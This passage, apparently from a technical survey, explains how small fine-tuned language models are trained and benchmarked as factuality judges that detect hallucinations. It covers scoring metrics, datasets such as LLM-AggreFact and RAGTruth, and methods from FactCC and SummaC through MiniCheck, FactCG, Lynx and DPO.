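# Small fine-tuned language models as factuality judges

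## What a factuality judge does and how it is scored

A factuality judge is a model that decides whether another model's statement is true, or whether a given source supports it. Language models write fluent text that contains false or unsupported statements, usually called hallucinations, and they write far more than people can check by hand. Developers use judges to compare models, filter training data, or catch errors before users see them. Many judges are large proprietary models available through a paid interface. Small judges, which have from under 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), do the same job on modest hardware.

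*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives a typical case. The source document is an interview transcript about airlines. One speaker expects the airlines to blame factors outside their control, "like weather and now labor problems". The other, Trippler, accepts the weather as an excuse ("Weather, I understand") but not labour. A language model wrote a one-sentence summary stating that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The summary is wrong about the weather, because Trippler accepts that excuse. The right verdict is "unsupported", and a judge has to combine remarks from two speakers to reach it.

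### Supported or true

*Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses a definition that Deren Lei and colleagues proposed in 2025. A claim is grounded in a document if an ordinary reader would generally agree that, according to the document, the claim is true. So a claim that repeats a mistake in the document is grounded, while a true claim is not grounded if the document doesn't address it.

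Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, found claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts in model-written descriptions of restaurants. For example, a model might add that a restaurant takes credit cards. This may be true, but they label it a "hallucination" because nothing in the supplied record shows it. They also mark such cases separately for users who want to treat them more leniently. *Lynx* (2024), a paper on a judge from the company Patronus AI, applies the same logic to irrelevant documents, so an answer that gets the question wrong but agrees with the supplied text counts as faithful.

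Checking a claim against real-world facts takes different evidence from checking it against a supplied source. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has separate test items for claims that contradict real-world facts and claims that contradict a supplied source. It also tests for responses that contradict themselves and responses that break an instruction. Without a document, a judge can use only the knowledge stored in its parameters. Small models store less knowledge than large ones, so most small judges check claims against a document.

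The two tasks overlap when a system searches for documents and then checks the claim against them. Tang and colleagues treat the two as the same basic operation. When there are several documents, they pass a claim if any single document supports it. This rule does not cover claims that need two documents read together. If the search returns the wrong pages, even a perfect judge will be wrong about whether the claim is true.

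### Scores, verdicts and rationales

The older kind of judge is a classifier. It takes a document and a claim and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a threshold above which a claim passes. Raising the threshold lets fewer unsupported claims through but also flags more supported ones. Researchers often tuned it on labelled examples from each dataset, which a developer facing a new kind of document does not have. Tang and colleagues instead fix it at the midpoint of the score range, 0.5 for most judges. They report that most classifiers return scores near the two ends anyway, so small shifts in the threshold change little. Ye and colleagues add that classifiers often need long documents cut short or split into chunks, which loses evidence.

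A generative judge writes its verdict in words, so it needs no threshold. It can also write out its reasoning, called a rationale. *Lynx* has its judge produce bullet-point reasoning followed by PASS or FAIL. The reader can then see which detail the judge flagged, which a classifier's score of 0.31 would not show. Rationales take extra computation because the model has to generate every word. Decision models, a third kind first used for this work in 2026, write no text and return a probability for each allowed verdict. Their calibration, meaning whether those probabilities match how often they are right, is therefore a separate question.

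Small judges are attractive first because factuality checking takes many calls to the judge, which makes a large model expensive. Tang and colleagues give the example of model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography. At the 2024 prices they used, checking about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents in rented computing time with a 770-million-parameter classifier.

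Prices have come down, but large generative models still cost more than the cheapest alternatives. In 2026, Liu and colleagues paid $10.97 to have the large generative model gpt-6-sol check 2,675 responses against their sources, at about two seconds per call. The cheapest decision model they tried cost 9 cents and took a third of a second per call. Some of the cheap models are proprietary, so the comparison is evidence about price more than about size.

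Privacy is another reason to use a small judge, since a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so scores collected months apart can come from the same judge, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model.

### Atomic facts

The airline sentence packs several statements together. Tang and colleagues split it into four atomic facts, each carrying one piece of information:

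- Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
- Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control.
- Experts disagree about the weather.
- Experts disagree about labour problems.

Only the third atomic fact fails, but the whole claim counts as unsupported because the usual rule requires every atomic fact in a claim to be supported. Splitting the claim shows where the error is and makes each check simpler.

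Splitting a claim into atomic facts also has drawbacks. Tang and colleagues typically found two to four atomic facts per claim, so splitting requires two to four times as many checks. It also makes false alarms more likely. If a judge correctly passes 95% of supported atomic facts and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully supported claim with three facts only 0.95³ of the time, or about 86%. Splitting can also change the claim's meaning. The worked example in the prompt that Ye and colleagues use concerns a parkway that opened after "almost two decades" of community requests, but the list of atomic facts omits the word "almost".

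Researchers disagree about whether splitting improves accuracy. Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit across judges and advised against splitting, but Ye and colleagues found a consistent benefit using a different prompt and newer models.

A related step rewrites a sentence so that it can stand alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this on seven datasets, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset.

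### Teachers, students and supervised fine-tuning

Training a judge takes labelled examples, which people produce slowly. Tang and colleagues note that datasets of real model errors with human labels are hard to enlarge and exist mostly for testing. The common solution is to have a large model, the teacher, produce the examples and to train a small model, the student, on them. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* lists one such student, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. It was trained on synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion. The teacher's mistakes enter the training set as correct answers unless someone filters them out.

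The basic training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given outputs. Let $x$ be the prompt, containing the document and the claim, and let $r$ be the teacher's output, say a rationale that ends in a verdict. The output consists of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, which are words or pieces of words. The student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and training lowers the loss

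$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of training examples. Ye and colleagues write the same objective without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.2). At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Each training step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the total.

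A classifier predicts only one thing, whether the claim is supported. Its loss for one example is the cross-entropy, $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, where $y$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, and $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to "supported".

Plain SFT is weaker when the output is long because it weights every token equally. In a 100-token rationale, the verdict may be only one term in the loss, so a student can get a fairly low loss by imitating the teacher's style and still misjudge the hard claims. SFT also never shows the student a bad output marked as bad. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds this by training on pairs of better and worse outputs.

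### Balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy is misleading because most claims in realistic data are supported. If 80 out of 100 claims are supported, a judge that labels every claim as supported is 80% accurate but misses all 20 unsupported claims.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by scoring the two groups separately and averaging:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

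$TP$ is the number of supported claims that the judge passed, and $FN$ is the number that it flagged (false alarms). $TN$ is the number of unsupported claims that it flagged, and $FP$ is the number that it passed (misses). Some papers treat the hallucination as the "positive" case, which swaps $TP$ with $TN$ and $FP$ with $FN$ but leaves the balanced accuracy unchanged.

The judge that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of ½(80/80 + 0/20), or 50%, the same as flipping a coin. Judge A, in the table below, passes 72 of the 80 supported claims and catches 12 of the 20 unsupported ones, for ½(0.90 + 0.60), or 75%. Its plain accuracy is 84%, only four points above that of the judge that passes everything.

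| Judge | Supported claims passed (of 80) | Unsupported claims caught (of 20) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Judge A | 72 | 12 | 84% | 75% |
| Judge B | 48 | 18 | 66% | 75% |

Judges A and B have the same balanced accuracy, so a user couldn't tell them apart by that figure alone, but they would be very different to work with. Judge B misses only 2 unsupported claims, compared with 8 for Judge A, but it raises 32 false alarms to A's 8, so nearly two thirds of B's warnings are wrong.

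### What the test sets contain

**LLM-AggreFact** is the main benchmark for checking claims against documents. Tang and colleagues assembled it from ten existing human-labeled datasets, and RAGTruth was added later as the eleventh. The table gives the test portions of the original ten.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries by fine-tuned summarisers | 558 | 10% |
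| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries by fine-tuned summarisers | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Interview summaries by language models | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Council-meeting summaries by language models | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences by human writers | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in language models' chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from four generative search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
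| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic facts from language models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers from six systems to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Language models' long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |

The labellers and their scales varied. Linguists labelled the TofuEval summaries, for example. Tang and colleagues converted all the labels to two classes, counting "partially supported" as unsupported. They excluded HaluEval because its errors are synthetic, and they wanted errors that models make without being asked to.

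The eleven-dataset version is much larger. Ye and colleagues count 59,740 claims in its development and test portions combined, which matches the 59.7 thousand rows listed in lytang's collection *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The original ten datasets account for about 28,000 of those, so RAGTruth, split into smaller claims, must supply more than half. But the headline score is an unweighted average over the datasets, so WiCE's 358 claims count as much as RAGTruth's thousands. Scores on small datasets are also noisy. AggreFact-CNN has only about 56 unsupported test claims, so correctly flagging one more raises the score on that dataset by almost a point.

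**FacTax-Benchmark** covers only summaries. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, drew on ten datasets covering two styles of news summary, dialogues, government reports and stories. They sorted the errors into five types: a wrong predicate, a wrong entity, a wrong time or place, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, and an addition with no basis in the document. The reports and stories are around ten times as long as the news articles, and their labels are consistency scores instead of a yes or no. Ye and colleagues dropped the reports and stories because they could not obtain the same versions of the documents. They kept a test set of 1,592 summaries, of which 49.4% are supported.

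Ye and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as sharing news articles but differing in the systems that summarised them, which probably understates the overlap. Both take their news portion from the part of AggreFact, an earlier collection, that contains summaries by the strongest systems of the time. A judge that does well on one benchmark is therefore more likely to do well on the other.

**RAGTruth** covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model should answer a request using the documents supplied with it. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) and collected 17,790 responses. The tasks were answering everyday questions, summarising news, and describing a business from its database record. In one answer, a model recommended an ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy "for the best pictures", but the source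 gave 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures.

Two annotators marked the hallucinated words in each response, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses as a whole and on 78.8% of the marked passages. Of the responses, 43.1% contain a hallucination, and nearly nine in ten of those come from the Llama and Mistral models, so the dataset provides little evidence about the errors of stronger models. *LUMINA* (2025), a later paper on hallucination detection, gives the split as 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing.

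Most of **HaluEval** is artificial. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built 30,000 of its items by having ChatGPT write wrong answers, dialogue replies and summaries, then pick the more plausible of two candidates each time. In one item, the right answer to a question about a politician's party is "Conservative" and the invented one is "Labour Party". A further 5,000 items are ChatGPT's ordinary responses to general requests. Three people who could use a search engine labelled each response, so this part tests claims against facts about the world. They found hallucinations in 19.5% of the responses, but Li and colleagues had picked the requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, so this is not its natural error rate.

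**HaluBench**, which *Lynx* introduced, has about 15,000 questions, each with a document and an answer. About 10,000 come from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth, and the other 4,000 from four question-answering datasets on finance, medicine, COVID-19 research and general reading. GPT-4o made half of those 4,000 answers wrong by slightly altering correct ones. Human experts checked 200 of the 4,000 and agreed with 94% of the labels, but only 90% in finance. Label errors limit how accurately any score can measure a judge. *Lynx* also reports plain accuracy, so a judge that passed every answer in the RAGTruth portion would score 82%, because 740 of the 900 are clean.

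All the machine-written text in these five collections comes from models of 2024 or earlier. A high score on them in late 2026 shows that a judge can catch the mistakes of Llama 2, ChatGPT and older summarisers, but current models may well make different mistakes.

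## 2019–2025: learning to judge by imitation

The first small factuality judges were trained on natural language inference, also called entailment. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, usually a sentence each, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Large collections of human-labelled pairs already existed. To judge factuality, researchers used the source document as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. They counted "entails" as supported and the other two answers as unsupported.

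Early attempts failed. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model of about 110 million parameters, on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset. On 503 sentences from model-written news summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Training on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, gave 52.1%. Neither dataset looks much like news articles paired with summarisers' mistakes. The comparison may have been a little harsh, though, because Kryściński and colleagues dropped the "neither" pairs before training, so the model never saw a claim that the premise doesn't address.

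### Errors made by rule

Kryściński and colleagues then built a training set without any human labels. Their program picks a random sentence from a news article and keeps it as a supported claim, since the article obviously supports it. Translating the sentence into another language and back gives a paraphrase, which also counts as supported. Simple edits turn these claims into unsupported ones:

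| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Name swap | coach Guy Luzon | coach Bordeaux |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

The program also repeats or deletes occasional words at random, so that the judge learns to ignore clumsy grammar. It produced just over a million examples, about half of them unsupported. FactCC, the BERT model trained on them, scored 74.2% on the same 503 sentences.

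Rules can generate only the kinds of error their writers anticipated. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved breaches of common sense in the summaries, which people spot easily but which are hard to write as editing rules. FactCC also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it can't catch errors that appear only when sentences are read together.

A second version, FactCCX, marks the passage in the article that is relevant to the claim and the words in the claim that look wrong. Paid annotators who saw these marks took 178 seconds per claim instead of 225 and agreed with one another more often, although agreement stayed low. The extra task lowered balanced accuracy by about a point.

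### Documents in pieces

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, argued that entailment models could do the job if they read shorter texts. In their example, a model reads a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. It gives a probability of 0.91 that the document entails the summary. SummaC instead runs the model on every pair of sentences. The table gives the resulting entailment probabilities:

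| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Let $E_{ij}$ be the number in row $i$ and column $j$. The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest number in each column, which is the best support for that summary sentence, and averages over the $N$ summary sentences:

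$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij} = \frac{0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04}{3} = 0.67$$

The unsupported third sentence now stands out at 0.04. Without it the score would be 0.985.

Laban and colleagues tested this on six datasets of news summaries. An entailment model trained on MNLI averaged 56.4% balanced accuracy when given whole documents and summaries, and 70.3% when given sentence pairs. Their second version replaced the maximum with 50 learned weights that use all the scores in a column. With a better entailment model, it reached 74.4%, the best result on those datasets at the time. FactCC averaged 62.8% on the same six. It scored 75.9% on its own test set but less than 60% on two of the others, an early sign that what it had learned from rule-made errors was rather narrow.

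Splitting up the document also causes errors. If a claim combines facts from two sentences, neither sentence entails it alone, and SummaC is likely to wrongly flag the claim as unsupported. Judging the airline summary requires combining remarks by two speakers, which no single row of the table could contain. Averaging can also hide a low-scoring sentence. If nine sentences in a ten-sentence summary score 0.99 and one scores 0.04, the summary still scores about 0.90.

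The benefit of splitting texts into sentences also depended on the entailment model. With the stronger model, the simple version of SummaC scored 72.1% whether it compared sentence pairs or whole texts, and 73.1% when it compared the whole document with one summary sentence at a time. So splitting the document partly compensated for a weak entailment model.

AlignScore, from 2023, used larger pieces of text and far more training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it works. AlignScore's developers converted datasets from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase and summarisation, into pairs of a context and a claim, and trained a 355-million-parameter model on 4.7 million of these pairs. The judge splits a document into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the text under test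 against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them. A chunk of that length can hold a dozen sentences, so the judge can handle a claim that draws on neighbouring sentences, but it still has trouble with a claim that draws on both the first and last pages.

Much of AlignScore's training data was poor. A model generated the supposedly wrong answers for the question-answering examples, and Wang and colleagues found that many of them were right. The resulting judge could be erratic about names and numbers. It gave 0.97 to a claim about "Archduchess Mari Louze" when the name in the document was Marie Louise. A claim about mountains 2,000 feet high scored 0.98, but it scored 0.02 when the number was written as 2000.

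Wang and colleagues cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it and trained the same kind of model again. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one. The average AUC rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. Their final judge reached 86.4%, but more of that gain came from starting with a newer model that had already learned entailment than from cleaning the data.

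### Thresholds fitted to the test

A judge needs a threshold to be used in practice, although AUC can be computed without one. Laban and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning a separate threshold on each dataset. Tang and colleagues later measured how much this tuning had raised the older judges' scores. The table gives average balanced accuracy on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact, first with tuned thresholds and then with a fixed one.

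| Judge | Fitted threshold | Fixed threshold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned weights | 71.3% | 62.1% | 9.2 |
| SummaC, simple version | 70.4% | 67.9% | 2.5 |
| AlignScore | 72.2% | 70.4% | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 75.1% | 74.7% | 0.4 |

The fixed-threshold scores better indicate how a judge will do on unfamiliar documents. SummaC's learned version drops the most under a fixed threshold and scores below the simple version. Its weights were learned from 10,000 of FactCC's rule-generated examples, so a score of 0.5 may have meant little on other kinds of text.

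### A judge for 817 questions

For their benchmark *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) needed to judge whether answers were true without a source document to check them against. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Human grading was expensive and hard for others to repeat, so they fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to label answers as true or false. This model was an early case of a language model trained to grade other models' answers.

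The training set has about 6,900 true and false reference answers that Lin and colleagues wrote, and about 15,500 model answers that people had labelled. It covers all 817 questions, so the judge has something close to an answer key for them. Lin and colleagues did not intend the judge to be used on other questions.

To find out how the judge would handle a new model, they trained versions of it without any answers from one model family and tested them on that family. For comparison, a second column in the table below shows how often a rule that calls every answer false would agree with people.

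| Answers from | Judge agrees with people | "All false" agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 96.2% | 79.6% |
| The same model, prompted for long answers | 79.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| A human participant | 89.5% | 6% |

Lin and colleagues report that the judge is 90–96% accurate, which holds for answers from most of the larger models but not for long answers. The training data had few long, carefully qualified answers, and the judge tended to get them wrong. For example, a human answer explained that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in Andersen's tale, and the judge marked it false.

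In the last row, the judge did worse than it would have by passing every answer, since 94% of the participant's answers were true. It disagreed with the human labels on 10.5% of the answers. At most 6 points of that can be false answers that it passed, so at least 4.5% of the answers must have been true ones that it flagged. Current models routinely write long, qualified answers, so this weakness would matter more today than it did in 2021.

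### A teacher that labels real mistakes

Lin and colleagues had real model errors and human labels, but only for one set of questions. FactCC had a million examples, but with artificial errors. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, looked for a way to get real errors in large numbers, and used a large model to label them:

1. They fine-tuned five T5 models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, to write summaries.
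2. All five summarised the same collection of news articles.
3. The teacher, Google's FLAN-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, decided whether each summary was consistent with its article.
4. The student, another 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on those verdicts together with ANLI, an entailment dataset made deliberately difficult.

The weak summarisers were included to produce summaries with mistakes. The teacher rejected 68% of the summaries from the smallest model and 14% of those from the largest. The process yielded about 1.4 million labelled summaries.

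On five summarisation datasets, an 11-billion-parameter model trained only on ANLI had an average AUC of 82.7%. Adding examples labelled by the teacher to its training data raised the average to 87.8%, above the teacher's own 84.9%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the student did better because it was trained on only one task, using the kind of text that appears in the test. Some of the teacher's errors may also have had little effect on the student, because scattered mistakes contain no pattern for it to learn.

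Most of the teacher's errors went in the same direction, however. Experts checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 89. Based on the published precision and recall, in ten of the eleven errors the teacher passed an inconsistent summary. A student could easily learn the same leniency, and AUC would not show it, since a judge that scores everything too high can still rank claims correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the real summaries or the better labels mattered more. They compared their data with Falsesum, an earlier method that edits human-written summaries to introduce errors, using 100,000 examples each time:

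| Summaries | Labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Edited human summaries | Falsesum's own | 80.8% |
| Edited human summaries | Teacher's | 85.3% |
| Model-written | Teacher's, some flipped to match Falsesum's error rate | 85.5% |
| Model-written | Teacher's | 86.4% |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement.

The same study found that training on FactCC's rule-made errors made the judge worse on unfamiliar articles. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on FactCC's examples scored 65.1% on summaries of articles from a different news source, compared with 85.0% for a model trained only on ANLI. A model trained on TrueTeacher's data, which came from the same news source as FactCC's, scored 85.7%.

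The most encouraging result for small judges came from T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters. Trained on ANLI and 100,000 TrueTeacher examples, it scored 81.9%, almost matching the 82.0% of the 11-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI alone. Better data made up for a fifty-fold difference in size, at least on news summaries.

### MiniCheck's made-to-order documents

TrueTeacher works where documents are plentiful and summarisers' mistakes can be used as training examples. Tang and colleagues wanted a judge for many other settings, including answers to expert-written questions, where even the questions are scarce. So they had GPT-4 write the training material from scratch. They also wanted every example to require checking several facts in one claim and combining sentences to check each fact, which older judges did badly.

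Their first method starts from a human-written claim and produces documents for it. An invented example of such a claim is "Cole won the 1998 race and coached the Finnish team."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. Here they are that Cole won the 1998 race and that Cole coached the Finnish team.
2. For each atomic fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together. For the race, they might be "The runner wearing number 27 won the 1998 race" and "Cole wore number 27 that day". For the coaching, they might be "The author of *Long Roads* coached the Finnish team" and "Cole wrote *Long Roads*".
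3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all four sentences in its own words, without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the passage again with one sentence left out. Without the sentence about Cole's number, nobody can tell who won, so the claim is unsupported. GPT-4 checks that the rest of the material doesn't give the missing fact away, and the document is discarded if it does.
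5. The program pairs every document with every combination of the atomic facts. The document that lacks Cole's number doesn't support the full claim or the fact about the race, but it still supports the fact about coaching.

Two atomic facts give five documents and three possible claims, for up to 15 examples, 7 supported and 8 unsupported. The same claim is supported by one document but not by another that differs by a sentence. A judge therefore can't do well by noticing that a claim sounds odd, which would often have worked on FactCC's errors, such as "coach Bordeaux".

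The second method starts from real documents, because GPT-4's passages don't much resemble the texts a judge will check in use. The program divides a document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence. The program then deletes each chunk's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks whether the shortened chunk still supports each atomic fact in the summary. GPT-4 also checks each summary against the other two chunks, which sometimes support it indirectly.

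Each method supplied about 7,000 examples. Humans checked 40 from each and found that 80% of the first method's labels were correct, as were 78% of the second's. A single human labeller averaged 85% and 88% on the same examples, so some of them were hard to judge.

*MiniCheck* used the 14,000 examples to train three judges, two of which also trained on 21,000 ANLI pairs that earlier entailment models had got wrong. On the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact, with fixed thresholds, the two 355-million-parameter judges scored 72.6% and 72.7%, and the 770-million-parameter judge scored 74.7%. AlignScore scored 70.4%, despite having more than a hundred times as much training data as the largest MiniCheck judge. GPT-4 scored 75.3% and Claude 3 Opus 74.1%, at several hundred times the cost of the largest MiniCheck judge. Newer models have long since replaced these two large proprietary judges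 from early 2024.

The judge's performance depended mostly on the synthetic examples. When Tang and colleagues removed them and trained the 770-million-parameter judge on the ANLI pairs alone, its score fell to 59.9%. Removing the examples from only one of the methods lowered the original score by 2 to 3 points. The elaborate construction of the examples also mattered. In a simpler version of the second method, GPT-4 summarised news articles and then inserted errors into the summaries. A student model trained on those summaries did worse than chance on held-out examples from the first method.

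Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which was later distilled from Llama-3.1-405B, is about nine times as large. Researchers still use both sizes for comparison. In 2026, *From Detection to Diagnosis* ran them alongside AlignScore and several other small judges, and Ye and colleagues compared several of the same judges.

### Longer chains of evidence

MiniCheck's examples required a judge to combine sentences, but usually only a few. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared them with real claims by counting hops, the linked relations a judge has to follow in the document. The claim "The mayor's brother runs the firm that built the bridge" takes three hops: mayor to brother, brother to firm, and firm to bridge.

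GPT-4o mapped the relations in each document and matched them to supported claims. Among the claims from MiniCheck's second method, 71% needed one hop and only 6% needed three or more. Among model-written claims in RAGTruth, between 16% and 25% needed three or more, depending on the task. A judge trained on MiniCheck's data would have had few examples of claims that need three or more hops.

FactCG's method deliberately builds longer chains. GPT-4o extracts the relations from a document as a graph, and a program selects a chain of three or four relations. GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the whole chain, which gives a supported example. To make an unsupported example with the same claim, GPT-4o removes one of the relations from the document, such as the one between the brother and the firm. Lei and colleagues made about 2,000 examples this way. They made another 14,600 from question-answering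 datasets whose questions already require several steps, by turning each question and answer into a statement.

The labels follow from how the program built each example, so no model decides them. Lei and colleagues see this as the way to avoid being limited by the teacher's accuracy. However, the method depends on GPT-4o completely removing the relation. If the document still states the relation elsewhere, the label is wrong, and unlike MiniCheck's first method, FactCG's method has no later check to catch the error.

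The best FactCG judge averaged 77.2% on the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.5% for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck judge and 75.9% for GPT-4o. It was built on DeBERTa, a model the same size as MiniCheck's smaller judges. Lei and colleagues ran each experiment once and went back to fitting a threshold to each dataset, arguing that commercial detectors let users adjust it. Under those conditions, a 1.3-point lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence that the judge would do better for a user who has no labelled examples.

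They also tested whether judges combine evidence from multiple sentences. They took supported claims that need at least two sentences from the document, then deleted one of those sentences. A judge that follows the evidence should pass the claim before the deletion and flag it afterwards.

| Judge | Passed before deletion | Of those, flagged after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76% | 18% |
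| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 71% | 34% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 45% | 54% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 70% | 38% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 76% | 45% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 78% | 37% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 71% | 46% |

The last column comes from Lei and colleagues, and the middle one is derived from their two published measures. The RoBERTa version of FactCG looks the most careful in the last column, but it flags more than half of the supported claims even when all the evidence is present. The DeBERTa version is better evidence for the method, since it improves on MiniCheck in both columns. But it still passes more than half of the claims it had correctly passed after a necessary sentence is removed. It must often rely on something other than the full evidence, perhaps shared words or general plausibility.

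### Judges that write out their reasons

Unlike these classifiers, Patronus AI's judge, Lynx, explains its verdict by writing out its reasoning first. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) describes it as a fine-tuned Llama 3 model in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning trains such a judge on the whole rationale as well as the verdict, which gives it more to learn from. In a MiniCheck example, the label shows only that the document doesn't support the claim, so the judge has to learn from thousands of similar cases which fact is missing. A written rationale can include the missing fact.

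*HalluGuard* (2025) says that Lynx outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but it doesn't distinguish between Lynx's two sizes, and the claim may not hold for the smaller one. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* used the 70-billion-parameter version because it did better than the 8-billion one in the paper's experiments. The paper also left out Lynx's results on four question-answering datasets because Lynx had been trained on them. About a quarter of HaluBench comes from the same four datasets, so a high score on that benchmark may partly reflect Lynx's familiarity with the material.

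FenCE, another judge from 2024, writes a critique of each claim and takes its evidence from several tools. This makes it useful for claims without a source document, though its verdicts then depend on what the tools return.

### Where copying stops

Training by imitation causes problems for judges that write out their reasons. Classifiers, unlike these judges, learn from contrast because they have only two possible verdicts, so any training step that makes "unsupported" more likely makes "supported" less likely by the same amount. MiniCheck and FactCG strengthen the contrast with pairs of documents that differ in one detail.

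Supervised fine-tuning trains the student only on the teacher's rationales, not on the many ways a rationale can go wrong. Suppose the teacher's rationale for the airline summary begins by noting that Trippler accepts the weather as an excuse, and ends with "unsupported". Training makes each of those words more likely, given the teacher's words before it. In use, the student has to continue from its own words. If it begins by writing that Trippler rejects the airlines' excuses, "supported" is a natural way to finish. The student was never trained to recognize that opening as a mistake or to recover from it.

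A developer can find such mistakes fairly easily by having the student judge the same claim several times and comparing each verdict with the known label. Imitation makes no use of the wrong attempts, even though they show where this particular student makes errors. More examples from the teacher may make these mistakes rarer, but imitation still never pairs one of the student's own bad rationales with a better one for the same claim.

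## 2024–2025: adding preference pairs to judge training

From 2024, developers also trained judges on pairs of outputs for the same claim, with one output marked as better. This let them use the wrong attempts that they discard when training by imitation. Most used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a general method for training language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning.

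A DPO training example has a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. For a judge, the prompt contains the document and the claim, and each output is usually a rationale and a verdict. In the airline example, the chosen output might contain the rationale that Trippler accepts the weather as an excuse, followed by the verdict "unsupported". The rejected output might contain a misreading of his position, followed by the verdict "supported".

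### From rewards to pairs

Before DPO, learning from preferences usually took two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model, which gives each output a score $r(x,y)$, so that outputs people preferred would score higher. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring outputs. The second stage maximises

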